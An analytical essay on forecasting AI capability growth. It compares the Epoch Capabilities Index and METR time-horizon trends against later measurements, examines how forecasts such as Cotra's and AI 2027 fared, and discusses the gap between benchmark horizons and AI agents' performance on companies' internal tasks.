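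Half the variation is a lot for one number to explain, but the other half remains unexplained. The analysis also filled in missing scores from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ECI's errors. Recent Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

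Human test-takers fit a single scale even less well. Most people can solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. If the ECI ranks a model above an average person because of the model's science scores, that ranking will be wrong for the puzzles. There is therefore no single score at which AI reaches "human level".

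Epoch AI considers two reasons why models improve at so many things together: a single underlying ability may affect everything they do, or customers may want many skills and developers may work on each separately. Both would produce similar benchmark scores, but they matter differently for forecasting. If developers have to fund each skill separately, a straight line in the ECI depends on their continuing to fund all of them, and a cut in spending on one skill would slow progress on that skill without slowing the others. The Claude models are slight evidence for separate skills, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

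### Usefulness and money

Ho and colleagues defend the single scale partly because it ranks models much as experienced users do and allows comparisons after individual benchmarks have become too easy. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the scale's predictions have an average R-squared of 0.81. To make the numbers easier to interpret, they suggest expressing a gain as a multiple of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They admit that people's sense of that jump is vague, and it may include speed and price, which the scale does not measure.

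These are good reasons to use the ECI to compare models or to notice an unusually large advance, but they don't show that progress is linear. A forecaster can still say that the ECI has risen steadily and expect it to keep rising, but this is a forecast of benchmark results. Using it to forecast changes in science or jobs requires evidence of how they change with the ECI.

Money could be a more meaningful unit than test scores, because the amount buyers are willing to pay for a model reflects what it does for them. It could also help interpret longer time horizons, since employers usually pay more for a day's work than for an hour's.

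So far, time horizons have been a poor guide to productivity. METR's studies found that AI tools at first slowed software developers down by about 20% and later sped them up by about 20%, though the second result has many caveats. Over roughly the same period, horizons rose from about one hour to five. Completing a five-hour test task is different from doing five hours of a developer's job, which may involve unclear goals and checking the AI's work. Companies also need time to change how they use the tools.

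Revenue is an imperfect measure of capability because it also depends on price and competition. Suppose a company cuts its price by 90% and customers use its model three times as much. Revenue falls by 70% although the model is doing three times the work. Competition can also turn small differences in capability into large differences in revenue, because most buyers may choose the best model even if it is only slightly better than the next. Statisticians can try to adjust for prices and quality, but that requires an estimate of how much more the new model is worth than the old one. Buyers' choices provide some evidence if both are on sale, but less for models released years apart, when the older one is no longer available and people have found new uses for AI.

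Forecasters with a narrower question can often avoid a general measure of capability. Someone worried about AI-assisted hacking could track successful attacks, the losses they cause or the price of insurance against them. Because losses are measured in dollars, an exponential rise in them would have a clear meaning, though part of it could come from more people becoming hackers or companies failing to fix old software.

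## How extrapolations have fared

Forecasters have used both the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to make predictions for specific dates, some of which can now be checked against later measurements. The oldest is from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027.

| Curve | Forecast made | Predicted | Measured |
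|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential in the 80% time horizon | April 2025 | About 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November |
| Exponential in the 50% time horizon, doubling about twice a year | January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 12 hours in February, about a working week by November |
| S-curve in the 50% time horizon | February 2026 | A ceiling of about 4.6 hours | About 12 hours in February |
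| Straight line in the ECI, 14 points a year | September 2026 | About 168 in November 2026 | 174 |

An extrapolation has an error of slope when its curve has the right form but the wrong growth rate. It has an error of shape when growth speeds up or levels off and the curve does not, or the reverse. A forecast can also predict a measure well but still mislead, because the measure is a poor guide to what people want to know. Only errors of shape are evidence against a whole family of curves, such as exponentials.

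### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that any AI system would have on software tasks at the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Cotra had rounded METR's seven-month doubling time to two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours, and added a little because recent growth might have been faster.

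Five weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, which it soon corrected to 12. The corrected figure was 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5's, while the median forecast for the whole year was 2.3 doublings. By March, Cotra found the forecast hard to believe and guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by December.

Cotra also worked out what other doubling times would have predicted. The last column of the table extends each curve from five hours in late November 2025 to the release of Opus 4.6, two and a half months later.

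| Trend | Doubling time | End of 2026 | Release of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 8.2 hours |

All three curves were too low for Opus 4.6, but within METR's 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as wide as the lower half of that range, the estimate for Opus 4.6 favours the 2025 trend over the seven-month trend by only about two to one. Cotra also revised the forecast because AI agents had recently written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

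METR's November update is a better test because the curves had had another year to diverge. According to Faisal, the update shows recent models completing tasks that take people about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon doubled every four months in the year after Opus 4.5. The trend since 2024 predicted this well, while the seven-month trend predicted far too short a horizon, so Cotra's main error was in the slope. This assumes that the new tasks are comparable with the old ones, which is doubtful given how far METR's January revision moved some horizons.

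Cotra's revised guess of over 100 hours now looks too high. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would take almost five months to reach 100 hours.

Cotra concludes that the previous year's growth would have been a better guide than the previous seven years'. That was true in this case, but expecting a further speed-up has also failed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The doubling time had shortened to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, but there was no large jump. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

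*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would fall below tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time in the November update still corresponds to tenfold annual growth, but the forecast period does not end for another year.

### The S-curve's ceiling

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve with a ceiling of at most about 4.6 hours, twice GPT-5's time horizon on the same tasks. The estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 was 2.6 times that ceiling, and even the low end of the estimate's range was above it.

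That comparison is slightly unfair, because Ge and colleagues used METR's original 170 tasks, while the estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from the later set of 228. GPT-5's horizon is 56% longer on the later set. Raising the curve's ceiling by 56% gives 7.1 hours, which is within the range for Opus 4.6, so the February estimate alone was not enough to reject the curve. A horizon of a working week, however, is more than five times the adjusted ceiling.

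The error was in the curve's shape, because growth did not level off where the curve did. Growth could still follow an S-curve with a much higher ceiling, which would look almost exponential at this stage.

The other forecast by Ge and colleagues, which multiplies separate S-curves for base models and reasoning, has not failed yet. It diverges from METR's exponential only from July 2026, so only models released since then can be used to test it. The ECI scores of November's new models show no sign of a slowdown, but a few months of data can't rule out one that has just begun.

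### AI 2027, behind schedule and then ahead

GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, but 25 minutes at 80%, the level on the *AI 2027* chart. To reach four hours by the end of 2025, the 80% horizon would have had to double about every 45 days. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, also reached 85% by August 2025. GPT-5 scored about 75%.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the chart showed a simplified version of their forecasting model, and that under the full model GPT-5 did not strongly contradict a path to superhuman coding in March 2027. This is a reasonable defence, because the early part of a superexponential curve looks much like an exponential. Suppose a horizon takes five months to double and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon is then only about 15% longer after a year than it would be with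 a constant doubling time, but about 30 times as long after three years. It becomes infinite after 50 months.

The shortfall in 2025 therefore shows that the charted path was too steep at the start, but it is weak evidence about whether doubling times will keep shrinking. So far they have shrunk from about seven months to 3.6 months. The scenario has been more accurate about the shape of the curve than about its timing, although a single speedup when reasoning models arrived could explain the same figures.

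In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared progress on each of the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions with the pace it had forecast. Overall, progress was about 65% of that pace. Averaging over individual predictions rather than categories of prediction gave 75%, which they considered a worse indicator. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, they raised their estimate to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives August 2027 to December 2028.

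Kokotajlo and colleagues said in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Progress that falls behind the scenario is therefore a smaller miss for their forecasts than the scenario's dates alone suggest.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. They were forecasting when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered the requirement to one year after seeing Opus 4.6. The median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

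Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 10.7 doublings longer. At a steady four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in September 2029. The mid-2028 forecast therefore depends on growth speeding up further.

By August, the group had lost some confidence in time horizons as a measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe "huge weaknesses" in forecasts based on them. It is unclear what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

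Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of one means AI has no effect, but it also changes the forecast. Suppose uplift rises from 1.25 to 1.5 in a year.

| Year | Uplift minus one grows exponentially | Uplift itself grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.6 |

In July, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was at 75% of the forecast pace. In November, they judged that AI's effect on the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. These judgements are compatible because they concern different quantities.

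The claim to be ahead, which relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic, is also much less certain. If the total speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's own effect could be from 1.2 to 2.6 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was responsible.

### The ECI above its line

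Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, a record ECI score of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The scale fixes GPT-5 at 150, so a line rising from there by 14 points a year reaches about 168 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was six points higher, more than five months ahead of the line. Lines starting from o3 and Opus 4.5 reach 169 and 163 respectively, so the size of the gap depends on the starting point, but Fable 5.2 is above all three lines.

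The 24 points gained since GPT-5 amount to 19 a year. A steeper straight line, an upward curve or a one-time jump would each explain this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 about a week later, which makes a fluke in one model less likely, although the same benchmarks contribute to both scores. This is also a short test of the estimate of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI published only two months before the record.

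A formula that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2025 converts ECI scores into time horizons, which allows a longer test. The horizon doubles with every 4.5 ECI points, so GPT-6 Astra's should be 4.2 doublings longer than GPT-5's 214 minutes, or about 67 hours. The update by Kinniment and colleagues put it at about a working week. The formula was therefore off by less than a factor of two, which is a good result given that the longest horizons were a few hours when it was fitted.

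### One burst of progress, several forecasts

These forecasts share much of their evidence. A single estimate, for Opus 4.6, made Cotra's median look too low, passed the S-curve's ceiling and helped persuade the *AI 2027* group to shorten its forecasts. If the errors of n forecasts all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the forecasts provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

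independent ones. With four forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. Had AI progress stalled in early 2026, the S-curve would have looked right and Cotra's median too high, again because of one event.

The results are strong evidence against an S-curve with a ceiling below ten hours, and they fit a doubling time of about four months much better than one of seven. But they can't show whether growth is still accelerating, because three doublings in a year could come from a constant doubling time of four months or from one that fell from 4.4 months to 3.6.

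### Extrapolated horizons and real work

Even a correct forecast of a test result may poorly predict what AI systems can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated horizons by converting the models' ECI scores into METR's units, then compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

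Naam estimates that on 1 September 2026 the extrapolated horizon of the best model from any company is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which makes those about 12 and 9 minutes. The other lengths in the table follow from Naam's ratios, if all the ratios use the same internal figures.

| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tasks | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
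| Extrapolated from the same model's ECI score | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| *AI 2027* path | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |
| Extrapolated for the best model from any company | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

The second row is the fairest comparison. The last row compares a company's internal results with a model that may belong to a competitor, and this mismatch accounts for about three-quarters of the apparent error.

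The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how its researchers use coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the tasks researchers give them that would take a person two to four hours. Fitting METR's formula to Naam's result (80% at 12 minutes) and this one (46% at 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of two and four) gives a steepness β of about 0.6 and a 50% horizon of just over two hours. Opus 4.6 had about the same steepness on METR's tasks, so the choice of an 80% threshold does not explain the gap.

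Converting ECI scores isn't the main source of the gap either. METR's own figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, nearly 20 times as long as two hours. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, which are easier to check. ErnestScribbler found that errors in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is far smaller than the gap.

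### Are the hours comparable?

The largest problem with Naam's comparison may be that it mixes task times from people who know the code with times from people who don't. METR's times come from people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers on some real fixes. If OpenAI's task lengths are for researchers who know the project, work that takes them 12 minutes might take METR's contractors 1 to 3.6 hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between twofold and sevenfold.

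Naam also responds to critics who suggest that some of the internal tasks were impossible. Even a few impossible tasks would greatly shorten the horizon measured at 80% success. If one task in ten is impossible regardless of length, an agent needs to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes the measured horizon about a third as long, given a steepness of 0.6. Real work does include experiments that can't succeed and requests based on a mistake, so a short horizon may partly reflect the work rather than the agent.

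Counting only unaided successes, however, would widen the gap. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas METR's agents work alone.

An average over internal tasks also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If both kinds of task take people about the same time, that difference corresponds to a roughly 60-fold difference in horizon at a steepness of 0.6. METR already expected horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and a 33-fold gap is consistent with that.

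*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are becoming automated. This is consistent with short internal horizons but doesn't confirm a factor of 41.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two had roughly tied on the ECI. Models with similar index scores can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are to one employer.

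### A fixed delay or a widening gap

Taken at face value, a 33-fold error is about five doublings. If horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tasks, they lag horizons on the tests by about 18 months. This would delay every forecast by the same amount, but growth would still be exponential.

Naam argues that the gap is widening instead, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. The 80% horizon would have to double 7.6 times to go from 12 minutes to a working week. That would take a little over two years at 3.6 months per doubling, but about four and a half years at seven months.

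Four months of internal data are a weak basis for choosing between those rates, especially if the tasks were changing. Help Net Security reports that researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks as 2026 went on, and that success rates generally rose within several categories of difficulty from January to August. Suppose agents improve from 60% to 70% on simple three-hour tasks and from 20% to 30% on complex ones, while complex tasks grow from a fifth of the three-hour tasks to half. Overall success on three-hour tasks would fall from 52% to 50%, and the measured horizon would shrink even though the agents had improved on both kinds of task.

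Giving each new model the same set of real tasks would avoid this problem. METR has begun something similar by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below". Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.
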